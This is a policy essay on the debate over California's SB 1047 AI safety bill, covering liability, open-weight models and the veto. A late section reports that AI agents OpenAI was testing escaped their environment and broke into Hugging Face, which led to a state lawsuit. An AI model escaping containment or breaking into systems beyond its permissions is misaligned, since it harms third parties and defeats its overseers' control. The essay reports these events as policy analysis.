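# Nathan Calvin's public defense of SB 1047 against its critics

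## What would SB 1047 have required, and what was Calvin's part in it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. The legislature amended it ten times and passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

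Nathan Calvin spent much of that year answering the bill's critics. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a technical research organization. He later moved to Encode. In California an outside organization can "co-sponsor" a bill, which means helping the legislator (the bill's "author") draft and promote it. SB 1047's three co-sponsors were the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. On 19 August 2024, Calvin told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that Wiener had grown interested in AI risk through conversations in San Francisco. Wiener put out an "intent bill" in 2023, a statement of aims with little detail, and then looked for organizations to turn it into full legislation. Calvin said the co-sponsors added technical substance to Wiener's intentions, and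 that Wiener himself was closely involved in the details. Calvin was therefore well placed to explain what the clauses meant, but he was not a neutral judge of whether they were wise.

### The bill as the legislature passed it

Nearly every duty depended on the definition of a "covered model". The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, and developers count them to measure the size of a training run.) Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, could also produce a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Calvin put the largest publicly known models at the time at about 10^25 FLOP, so the bill covered no existing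 model. He expected the first covered models in 2025.

The harm to be prevented was "critical harm", which the text defined narrowly:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious enough crime if a person did them;
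- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm done with information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut down every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from later modifications by other people, and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The bill would also have required the developer to publish a redacted version of the protocol and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

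Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. The next section covers what it would have meant for harm done by others.

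Other duties would recur for as long as the model stayed in use. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted audit report. A senior officer would sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General, and the developer would report safety incidents to the same office within 72 hours. Employees who reported violations or dangerous models to the state would be protected from retaliation, and operators of large computing clusters would have to identify their biggest customers. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Calvin for 80,000 Hours, slightly overstated the requirements in notes added to the episode, telling listeners that developers would have to publish their test results. The bill required developers to record and keep those results, and to publish only the protocol and the audit report.

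Under the bill, only the Attorney General could sue for civil penalties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

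The final wording on fine-tuning appears to contain a drafting error. It makes the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy, as a "derivative" of the original, when the fine-tuning stays below the FLOP limit but costs *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out cheap fine-tunes, the case everyone was arguing about. Rodriguez and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Guide to SB 1047*, both took the rule to mean that the original developer is responsible for any fine-tune costing under $10 million. That was very probably the intention, but a court would have had to depart from the literal wording to apply it.

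### How the text changed between February and August

Much of the disagreement over SB 1047 was between people describing different versions of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions, including the introduced and final ones. The table gives the dates when the most disputed provisions changed.

| | 7 February | 16 May | 5 June | 20 June and 3 July | 19 and 22 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
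| **Threshold** | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance; no cost floor | Over 10^26 FLOP, or enough computing to match such a model of 2024; no cost floor | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Same; a state office may reset the FLOP figure from 2027 | Same |
| **Fine-tuning** | Any modified copy is a derivative of the original | Same | No longer a derivative above 25% of the original computing | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 FLOP | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |
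| **Legal standard** | "Reasonably exclude" danger to earn an exemption; "reasonable assurance" in the protocol | Same | Reasonable assurance for both | Reasonable assurance; no exemption | Reasonable care |
| **Perjury clause** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **State office** | Frontier Model Division, Department of Technology | Same | Same | Division moves to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | No Division; the Agency issues rules, which a nine-member board approves |

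The exemption in the third row was a large part of the original design. The February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to determine before training whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability". If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the same scheme. The June text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), required only reasonable assurance against danger and added that this did not mean full certainty. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial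 Intelligence Models Act* (2024) proposed dropping the exemption altogether. From then on, every developer of a covered model had the same duties.

The cost floor was added on 5 June, two weeks after the Senate first passed the bill, which the law firm Orrick (2024) dates to 21 May. Critics who complained in May that the definition would cover cheaper models as methods improved were reading the text correctly, but the complaint was out of date by July. Calvin said that criticism on behalf of startups had led Wiener to add the floor. In August, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, a podcast discussion with two other policy writers, he connected several of the last changes to requests from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He also told 80,000 Hours that the Frontier Model Division was abolished partly because California had a huge budget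 deficit and the bill was before the appropriations committee.

### Opponents and supporters

Calvin named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) as perhaps the bill's loudest opponent. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, also opposed it, as did many founders, Meta and, more quietly by Calvin's account, Google. The best-known opponents among researchers were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng, and Yann LeCun of Meta, who called many of the risks science fiction. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill from early on. In April, CalChamber (2024) called its requirements "confusing and infeasible."

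The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the service workers' union SEIU, and a few AI startups. KQED reported in August that Anthropic had written to Wiener the month before that it could not support the bill without amendments. Many people took this as opposition, but Calvin insisted that the company's formal position had been neutral. After the August amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

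### Calvin's case for acting early, and in California

Calvin argued most often that the bill required little that was new. The leading companies had already promised the White House, and later a summit in Seoul, that they would test for serious risks and take security seriously. SB 1047 would have attached legal consequences to those promises. He thought this was necessary because each company gains by releasing quickly, so competitive pressure leads companies to abandon voluntary promises. The Assembly committee's June analysis supported him on the facts, noting that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow.

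In the same answer to Rodriguez, Calvin called the bill "pretty remarkably modest" and compared the size of the step to the European Union's AI Act. These descriptions are in some tension. Both can be true if most of the gain lies in enforcement, which is roughly what he believed. But a yearly outside audit and a legal bar on releasing a dangerous model do more than add penalties to old promises, and companies that had made those promises in good faith could reasonably object to the new requirements.

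His second argument was that a legislature that waited until the danger was obvious would act too late. The computing used in training was growing faster than exponentially, he said, while the bill had already taken most of a year and would need longer to take effect. He compared the cost of precautions to fire insurance, which people buy without being certain that their house will burn. He also thought that liability suited an uncertain subject, because a company whose models did no harm would owe nothing. Rodriguez objected that this made the bill sound free when it was not. Calvin then argued instead that testing and compliance are cheap compared with training, and elsewhere in the interview he guessed at a single-digit percentage. She was right to press him, because a developer of a harmless covered model would have owed no damages but would still have had to write the protocol, run the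 tests and pay the auditor.

Dean Ball, then of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and one of the more careful critics, thought there was too little evidence of such dangers to legislate on. Rodriguez raised a related worry with Calvin, that supporters might use up their political capital on a bill that would look wrong in a year. Calvin was unsure but doubted that political capital runs out in this way. He said that coalitions grow with use, and mentioned a Wiener bill on car break-ins that had needed at least three attempts. He also said the text was deliberately vague, relying on reasonable care and outside standards rather than a fixed list of precautions. This is a fair answer to the worry that the rules would become outdated, but it is less convincing as a reply to someone like Ball, who doubts that there is yet a risk to regulate.

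Calvin, who had worked in the US Senate for a year, said that federal rules would be "much better" than a state law but that he saw no prospect of them. Congress had been promising a data privacy law for years without passing one, while California had gone ahead on privacy and green energy. President Biden's executive order on AI overlapped with the bill, but Calvin warned that a court or a new administration could undo it, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

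Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House and a member of Calvin's own party, objected that AI should be regulated federally. By Calvin's account, she thought legislation premature, pointed to work already under way in Washington, and cited Li's letter against the bill. OpenAI also asked for federal rules in its letter opposing the bill. Ball went further, arguing that California should not be governing the whole country. Calvin had little basis for denying that the bill would have this effect, because he told 80,000 Hours that California's power here came more from the size of its market than from the companies located there. A firm that wants to sell in the state, he said, will usually change its product everywhere. He cited as a precedent Proposition 12, the California rule on the housing of pigs, which the US Supreme Court upheld even though it affected farms in other states.

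Calvin replied to the federal objection that Congress could override the state whenever it liked, and the final text did provide that the act gave way wherever federal law preempted it. But this safeguard depends on Congress acting, and he had described Congress as unable to pass a privacy bill. If he was right about the stalemate, California's rules would have stood as national rules for a long time, whether or not they were good. The real disagreement between Calvin and Ball is over whether that is worse than having no rules, which depends mostly on how likely one thinks the catastrophes are.

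### The veto, and what came after

The Senate approved the bill 32 to 1 in May. By the end of August, the Assembly had voted for it 48 to 16 and the Senate had approved it again, 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's bill history. Senate opposition grew while the bill became milder, which fits Calvin's complaint that each round of amendments seemed to make the critics louder.

In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of Calvin's argument. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and promised that California would not abandon its responsibility, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025) quotes him. But he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Calvin had conceded part of that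 point six weeks earlier, when he told Rodriguez that some dangerous models would certainly fall below the threshold. He defended the threshold as one that developers could at least identify without guessing.

Newsom then appointed a working group, with Li among its leaders, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report. The legislature passed it and Newsom signed it in September 2025. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Wiener's office, lists its main duties: the largest developers must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, report critical incidents within 15 days, and not punish whistleblowers. The bill creates no new liability for harm. Unlike SB 1047, it also does not require developers to remain able to shut a model down, according to the committee's July 2025 analysis. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million,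 according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which also records Anthropic's support. Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53.

In August 2024, Calvin said he thought the companies fighting SB 1047 had misjudged their own long-term interest. If government waited for "a really horrific catastrophe", he predicted, the rules that followed would probably be "a lot less nuanced and deferential". SB 53, the lighter law passed a year later, tells us little about whether he was right, because it came after a veto and an expert report rather than a catastrophe. It does count against a version of the forecast that people sometimes remember, in which defeating SB 1047 would itself lead to something harsher. Calvin also claimed that the public would not put up for long with an industry trying to stop all rules on models at the first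 bill. That claim held up better, since the same senator got a successor through the legislature within thirteen months.

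## Would developers have been liable for what others did with their models?

Under the final bill, a developer that failed to take reasonable care might have owed the state penalties and damages for a catastrophe that somebody else caused with its model. Calvin thought victims could already sue a careless developer under ordinary law. But Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill created a liability software makers had never had, and placed it on the wrong party.

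### The case for punishing only the person who misuses a model

On 2 August 2024, a16z (2024) set out its legal objections in a letter to Wiener, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Federal law already makes it a serious crime to create weapons of mass destruction, develop bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks, with or without an AI model. The firm argued that a further law aimed at the technology "rather than penalizing bad conduct" would bring little benefit and impose large costs on developers whose users had harmed no one.

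The letter's narrower point about timing is harder to answer. American law usually begins to regulate a technology when a company offers it to customers. Even strict liability for defective products, under which a maker pays for harm no matter how careful it was, applies only to companies that sell or distribute the product. SB 1047's duties would have begun before training and covered even models that were never released.

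Anjney Midha (2024), a general partner at the firm, had been blunter in June. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, he described AI models as neutral tools, no different from databases, and asked how a developer could prove that its model had no dangerous use. The bill required only reasonable assurance, not proof.

Calvin said on The Cognitive Revolution that a16z had called for zero liability at the model level, which was nearly accurate. Midha said "There should be zero liability at the model layer" in an edited podcast interview on the firm's website, which carries a notice that such posts give the views of individuals, not the firm. In its letter to Wiener, a16z argued only that developers' existing liability was limited and that SB 1047 would expand it.

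### What negligence law already required

A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Some people in AI safety wanted strict liability for AI developers, but Calvin stressed that SB 1047 did not impose it. If a terrorist used a covered model, the developer could still defend itself by showing that its testing and safeguards had been reasonable.

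In answer to a16z, Calvin told 80,000 Hours that everyone has a duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm, and that no rule of the common law (the law that judges develop case by case) excuses a company because the harm came from a computer. He thought that people in the industry had drawn the wrong lesson from Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress wrote that exemption specifically for platforms, not for software in general.

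On this view, the bill would mostly have made executives notice a duty they already had. A principle scattered through old court decisions is easy to overlook, so Calvin wanted it in a statute, "directly in front of the people in the C Suite". He said he had some indication that the debate had already made people inside the companies more aware of that duty.

This argument fits the August text much better than the earlier ones. The August text required "reasonable care", which concerns conduct and asks whether the developer did what a sensible developer would do. Earlier versions required "reasonable assurance" about the result, so the developer had to reach some level of confidence that its protocol would prevent an unreasonable risk. "Reasonable assurance" had little history in this setting, and a16z complained with some justice that the bill explained only what the phrase did not mean.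 Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that assurance had probably been the more demanding standard, and that the change made the bill less rigorous about safety but more predictable in court. The bill therefore did require more than negligence law when a16z wrote its letter, but that part of the complaint was out of date three weeks later.

The rest of the complaint still applied after the amendments. The bill required yearly audits and a published safety protocol, which negligence law does not, and under negligence law a careless company that harms nobody owes nothing. Brookings wrote that the amended bill let the Attorney General sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The final text did limit the largest penalties to violations that had caused harm or an imminent threat, but it also let the Attorney General seek a court order over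 other violations. Calvin's description of the bill as a reminder is fair to the standard of care but understates the enforcement.

The bill gave victims no new right to sue, so an injured person would still have had to bring an ordinary negligence claim. The bill could have helped that claim, because California courts can presume negligence when a defendant has broken a safety statute and the breach caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent.

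### The bank that never signed the license

In its letter, a16z argued that developers' existing liability was small because of the contracts between developer and user that come with most software. Citing *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, the firm said these contracts in practice bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss", meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property.

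Calvin replied that a contract binds only the people who make it. A user might accept a license that disclaims all of the developer's liability, then break into a bank with the model's help. The disclaimer may prevent the user from suing the developer, but it doesn't bind the bank, which, as Calvin said on The Cognitive Revolution, never signed anything. He called the firm's argument "a little bit sloppy" and thought its chief legal officer should have known better.

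He was right about contracts, and the point applies to most of the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. People killed by an engineered virus would not have signed the license either, and their deaths are not a purely financial loss. The bank is a weaker example because California courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, even between strangers. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost trade because of a gas leak near Los Angeles, and a bank that lost only customers while its systems were down might fail for the same reason. Although the license would not block its claim, the bank would also have to prove carelessness and causation.

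SB 1047 also went further than existing law on waivers. The final text would have voided any contract term in which a developer tried to waive liability under the act or pass it to users in exchange for access to the model.

### Engines and opioids

Rodriguez put to Calvin the common analogy that holding an AI developer liable is like suing an engine maker because a car with its engine hit someone. Midha had used a stronger version, in which the owner had modified the car. Calvin found the comparison useful up to a point, but he described a different case. In his version, the manufacturer could build the engine in several ways, and some designs would explode if a driver treated the car in a certain way, perhaps one the driver should have avoided. He said the manufacturer can be liable if it had a reasonable safer alternative and did not use it.

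That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that misuse always frees the manufacturer from liability. It also shows that an AI case would depend on whether the developer had a reasonable alternative. A developer that skipped its tests or left out ordinary safeguards clearly had one. This is much less clear when a user has removed the safeguards from a downloaded model. The analogy also has a weakness that Calvin did not mention. An exploding engine hurts people by failing, whereas a bioweapon attack requires someone who decides to kill. Courts are less willing to hold a manufacturer liable for a stranger's deliberate crime, although they sometimes do when the crime was foreseeable.

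His other comparison, with the lawsuits against Purdue Pharma over the opioid crisis, is closer to deliberate misuse. Before those suits, he said, holding a drug company responsible on such a scale for the misuse of its product would have looked novel and difficult. But after many people were harmed, courts felt strong pressure to find someone responsible under existing law. Calvin expected courts to face the same pressure after an AI catastrophe.

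This is a plausible forecast of how courts behave, but it is weaker evidence of what developers already owed in 2024, because the states accused Purdue of marketing its painkiller deceptively, not just of failing to foresee abuse. An AI company that had been candid about its model's dangers would be in a better position. The comparison also concedes a point to the other side, because if developers learn the extent of their duty only after a disaster, from a court under pressure to find someone to pay, existing law is about as unpredictable as the critics feared the bill would be.

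### Ball's prosecutor

Dean Ball did not deny that negligence law applies to software in principle, but he argued that software companies are hardly ever held liable under it. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that cyberattacks on flawed software do billions of dollars of damage every year, and that the companies that wrote the software do not pay for it. He believed this freedom from liability was part of the reason the industry had done so well, and he thought proposals to end it were disastrous. Without SB 1047, courts might have gone on treating AI developers the same way, whereas the bill would have made their liability certain.

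Ball thought supporters had misrepresented existing law "a little bit". He singled out Wiener, who he said had called the bill's liability "profoundly narrower" than what developers already faced. Ball said nobody could know that, because courts had not yet worked out how existing law applied to AI.

Calvin conceded that current law was ambiguous and that few negligence suits against software developers had succeeded. He attributed this to the difficulty of showing what was reasonable, what was foreseeable and what caused the harm, rather than to any immunity in software licenses. Earlier in the discussion he had said that nobody quite knew what reasonable care meant for a developer of frontier models, and that this vagueness had both drawbacks and benefits. He told 80,000 Hours that there is "a very real argument" that victims could sue. This careful version of his position is defensible,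 but it is much weaker than Wiener's claim as Ball reported it, and somewhat weaker than Calvin's own talk of reminding companies about responsibilities "they already have".

Ball worried mainly about how a case would go in practice. After a cyberattack, investigators seldom know exactly which tools the attacker used, let alone what the attacker typed into a language model. They might learn only that a particular model had played some part. A California prosecutor hoping to make a national name could bring a novel case on that thin evidence. A single judge would then have to decide when a model had "materially enabled" a harm and what counted as proof. Since companies sell the same model everywhere, one bad ruling could set the standard for the country.

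Calvin offered to answer the prosecutor example directly, but the host moved on to other scenarios, and when Calvin came back to it he discussed only the judge. He said that under the common law of torts, big single cases can settle the law for years, and he agreed with Ball that this is "crazy". He is right about how tort law works, so the danger existed before SB 1047. The bill may have reduced it slightly, because the final text listed what courts should consider when judging reasonable care: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

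Calvin could have added that thin evidence usually hurts the side that has to prove its case. The Attorney General would have had to show that the company breached the act and that the breach was connected to the harm, and a missing chat log would make that harder. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts. But Ball's scenario does not depend on the state winning. A company facing a long case, an uncertain standard and a possible order against its main product may settle, and other companies will adjust to the settlement. Calvin had no real answer to that beyond his view that the same could happen without the bill.

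### What liability costs if the danger is unreal

When Rodriguez pressed Calvin on his claim that liability costs a harmless developer nothing, he argued instead that compliance would be cheap. He estimated that it would add single-digit percents to the cost of training, based on conversations with people who knew what the measures involved. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be $1 million to $9 million. He gave no breakdown, and some of the work would not shrink with the size of the model, since an audit of a $100 million model needs many of the same steps as an audit of a $1 billion one. a16z pointed out that auditors had no agreed benchmarks for AI safety, which would tend to raise the price. But the leading developers were already paying for much of this work. Calvin mentioned the testing that OpenAI had described in its system card for GPT-4, and only the expense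 beyond such existing work should count as a cost of the bill.

If Calvin's estimate was right, complying could have cost a developer almost as much as the maximum fine for a first violation, which was 10 percent of the computing cost and could be imposed only after harm or an imminent threat. A developer with compliance costs that high, considering only fines, would have saved money by ignoring the rules. Deterrence would have depended mostly on damages and court orders, the unpredictable remedies that worried Ball.

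Rodriguez also mentioned the bill's effects on incentives, which is the more serious point. Liability would cost developers almost nothing in a harmless world only if they knew the world was harmless, and Calvin's own case for the bill was that nobody knew. Developers would therefore have to insure against a verdict that may never come, or delay a release that would have done no damage. The expense may well be justified, for the same reason people buy fire insurance, but developers would bear it even if the risks turned out to be imaginary.

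### California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 added no liability for harm and penalizes only breaches of its own rules, so California's first big attempt to hold a frontier developer responsible for a loss of control relies on older law.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their enclosed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or obstructs the community at large. The caption does not mention negligence. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes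 after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same competition statute and asks for an injunction. The hacked bank in Calvin's example would be an injured party suing for compensation, and neither suit is that kind of claim.

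The state's case supports Calvin's general view that existing law can reach AI developers without a special statute, at least to the extent that a state attorney general was willing to bring a major case on that basis. It does little for his specific claim about negligence, and no court has yet ruled on the case. It is closer to his Purdue comparison, because states also brought public nuisance and deception claims against the opioid companies. Bonta also directly addresses one of the difficulties Calvin admitted, by calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleging that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped.

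The suit looks rather like the novel case by a California official that Ball had warned about, but it came without SB 1047, so vetoing the bill did not prevent it. He had also imagined that the evidence would be thin, but OpenAI ran the agents itself and has published detailed reports on what happened.

The suit cannot settle whether a developer should answer for other people's crimes, because no outsider misused the model. The lawsuits that at least eight other states had already brought against OpenAI are more relevant to that question. Boone reports that they include allegations that ChatGPT coached people to hurt or kill others. The Hugging Face break-in is a problem mainly for the position Midha took in 2024. He wanted the law to pursue malicious users rather than model developers, and he thought it highly unlikely that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction. The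 break-in involved no malicious user to pursue, though it was far less serious than the scenario he dismissed as unlikely.

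## Would the bill have ended open-source AI or driven startups away?

A company that offers its model only over the internet can monitor how people use it, fix its safeguards and cut off customers. A company gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Most people in the debate called this "open source". Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train it further, and nobody can recall the copies. SB 1047 would have required developers to take care over what other people did with modified versions of their models, so open release was the hardest case for the bill.

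Removing a model's safeguards also takes little data. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, recorded with Calvin and Dean Ball in May 2024, the host Nathan Labenz described research in which further training on a small set of ordinary, harmless chat examples undid a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, compared the amounts of data used in training and fine-tuning. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one for every 65 million in the original training. The committee supported the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a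 model that strangers might retrain with almost a third of the original computing power.

### Howard's list of numbers and Ball's gradual death

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned in June 2024 that if developers were liable for bad uses of products built on their technology, they would stop distributing open models, and startups and academic research would suffer. He was describing something close to strict liability, which SB 1047 did not impose. His prediction could still have come true if companies had not trusted that taking reasonable care would protect them from liability.

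Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had a more principled objection, and Calvin named him when Luisa Rodriguez asked which critics he respected. According to Calvin, Howard thinks releasing a model amounts to publishing a very long list of numbers, and that government should never be able to stop someone from doing that. Howard doesn't rule out the risks, but he thinks the world is better off when everyone can use, study and improve the technology. In his essay *What Policy Makers Need to Know About AI* (2024), he asked lawmakers to regulate the deployment of models in products but not their release.

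Calvin told 80,000 Hours that he had spent a summer at the American Civil Liberties Union and understood the appeal of a hard line. But he said some long lists of numbers might be able to shut down the electric grid, and he compared Howard's argument to saying that "Plutonium is just a combination of molecules". The comparison shows that describing a thing by its parts does not make it safe. It doesn't answer the point about publishing, since files aren't scarce the way plutonium is, and American law protects a lot of dangerous information. A better reply to Howard is that his own rule would miss someone who downloads a model to plan an attack. That person deploys no product that a regulator could inspect, so if the law ignores the model's release, regulators have no other chance to act before the harm.

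In May, Ball called the bill "a legislated gradual death of open source AI". He did not think it would make existing models illegal, and he allowed that another generation of open models might be lawful too. But the May text set no minimum cost, so more models would have crossed the threshold as computing grew cheaper. Ball added that truly independent AI research is harder without open weights, and that Calvin was more willing than he was to accept that loss.

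Calvin broke in to agree that open release would have to stop beyond some level of capability, unless researchers found methods such as making weights that destroy themselves or resist further tuning. Later he said that open release was good for studying current models, but that he expected it to become unsafe at some point. So the two men largely agreed about what the bill would do to the most capable open models, but disagreed about whether that effect was justified and whether the law or the companies should decide.

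The cost floor that Wiener added on 5 June made the word "gradual" much less convincing. Because the definition now included a fixed price, better and better models would fall outside the bill as computing got cheaper. By August Calvin was making this argument himself, saying that the strongest open model costing less than $100 million would improve a lot every year and that the bill would never cover it. He also pointed out that Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum and a strong supporter of open models, thought the bill reasonable.

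### What the shutdown duty covered

Many opponents, including Fei-Fei Li, said the shutdown requirement would make open release impossible, because no developer can switch off a model on someone else's computer. Calvin replied that the requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. The final text from the California Legislature supports his reading. It defines a full shutdown as stopping a covered model's training, any "covered model controlled by a developer", and any derivatives the developer controls.

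The wording had been less clear in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source users that their downloads would contain no "immutable kill switch", but its summary of the definition limited only the derivatives to those the developer controlled, and put no such limit on the covered model itself. Readers of that draft had some reason to worry, although the committee's intention was plain.

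Calvin did not mention one small exception. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the final text, operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the machines of any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, including machines that were only running a model. Very few users of open models rent computing on that scale.

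Calvin went further and said that the bill never used the words "open source" and treated open developers differently only in their favor, through the shutdown exemption. The first claim is wrong, because the final text reserved a seat on the state board for a member of the open-source community. The second describes the bill's wording accurately but is misleading about its effect. Developers had to take reasonable care that safeguards would hold in derivatives as well as in the original model, and that people could trace harmful actions to the model responsible. Both are much harder once outsiders have the weights. Calvin acknowledged the difficulty with safeguards, though he noted that users can also trick closed models into ignoring theirs. The developer of a closed model can at least fix the weakness afterwards.

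In August, Ball also warned on The Cognitive Revolution that the state's rules for yearly audits might require auditors to examine how customers use a model. An open developer does not have that information, so it could fail its audit without doing anything wrong. Calvin described the planned rules as fairly narrow, covering how to conduct an honest audit rather than how to build a model. The bill's text did not rule out the requirement Ball described, but the state had to consider comments from the open-source community before issuing the rules.

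### What Llama 3.1 405B cost

Calvin argued that the bill would have little effect on existing open models. He told Rodriguez that the largest, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had cost "well under $100 million" to train, according to the best estimates he had seen. Labenz had estimated about $200 million in May, while Meta was still training the model.

Labenz took the roughly 6 million hours of H100 chip time that Meta had reported for a smaller Llama model, scaled up, and multiplied by a rental price of $4 an hour. His total implies about 50 million hours. When Meta released the larger model in July, its model card gave the actual figure as 30.84 million. That comes to $123 million at Labenz's price and $62 million at $2 an hour, and the cost passes $100 million at about $3.24 an hour. Calvin's claim of "well under" $100 million therefore holds only at the lower end of 2024 prices, and the bill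 would have used the average price at the start of training, when the chips were harder to get.

His conclusion is still correct, because a covered model had to exceed a computing threshold as well as a cost threshold. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, 38 percent of the 10^26 needed, so the bill would not have covered the model regardless of its cost.

### Who would have answered for a modified model

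Calvin gave Rodriguez an example in which Meta tests a future "Llama 7", finds that it can easily discover unknown flaws in critical infrastructure, and trains it to refuse requests to do so. Meta then publishes the weights, and somebody removes the refusals for very little money and causes a catastrophe. Calvin thought Meta should not be able to disclaim all responsibility for something so foreseeable. Under the August text, the division of responsibility would have depended on the size of the original model and of the modification.

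If the original model is below either threshold, nobody has any duty under the act. That remains true even if someone fine-tunes the model to be dangerous, because the act's fine-tuning rules apply only to covered models. Criminal law and ordinary negligence law still apply to everyone involved.

If someone spends $1,000 to strip the safeguards from a covered model that cost $150 million, that person is not a "developer" and has no duties under the act. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary of the changes, states that nobody who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of computing takes on any obligations. The original developer must still have taken reasonable care to prevent the removal. The drafting error about cheap fine-tunes, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeats without comment, would probably not excuse the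 developer, because the act separately required it to test for the risks of later modifications, which it defined to include removing safeguards.

Since anyone could foresee that someone would remove the model's safeguards, the developer's best defense would have been tests showing that the model could not cause a catastrophe even without them. If the tests showed that it could, the bill would probably have barred the developer from publishing the weights.

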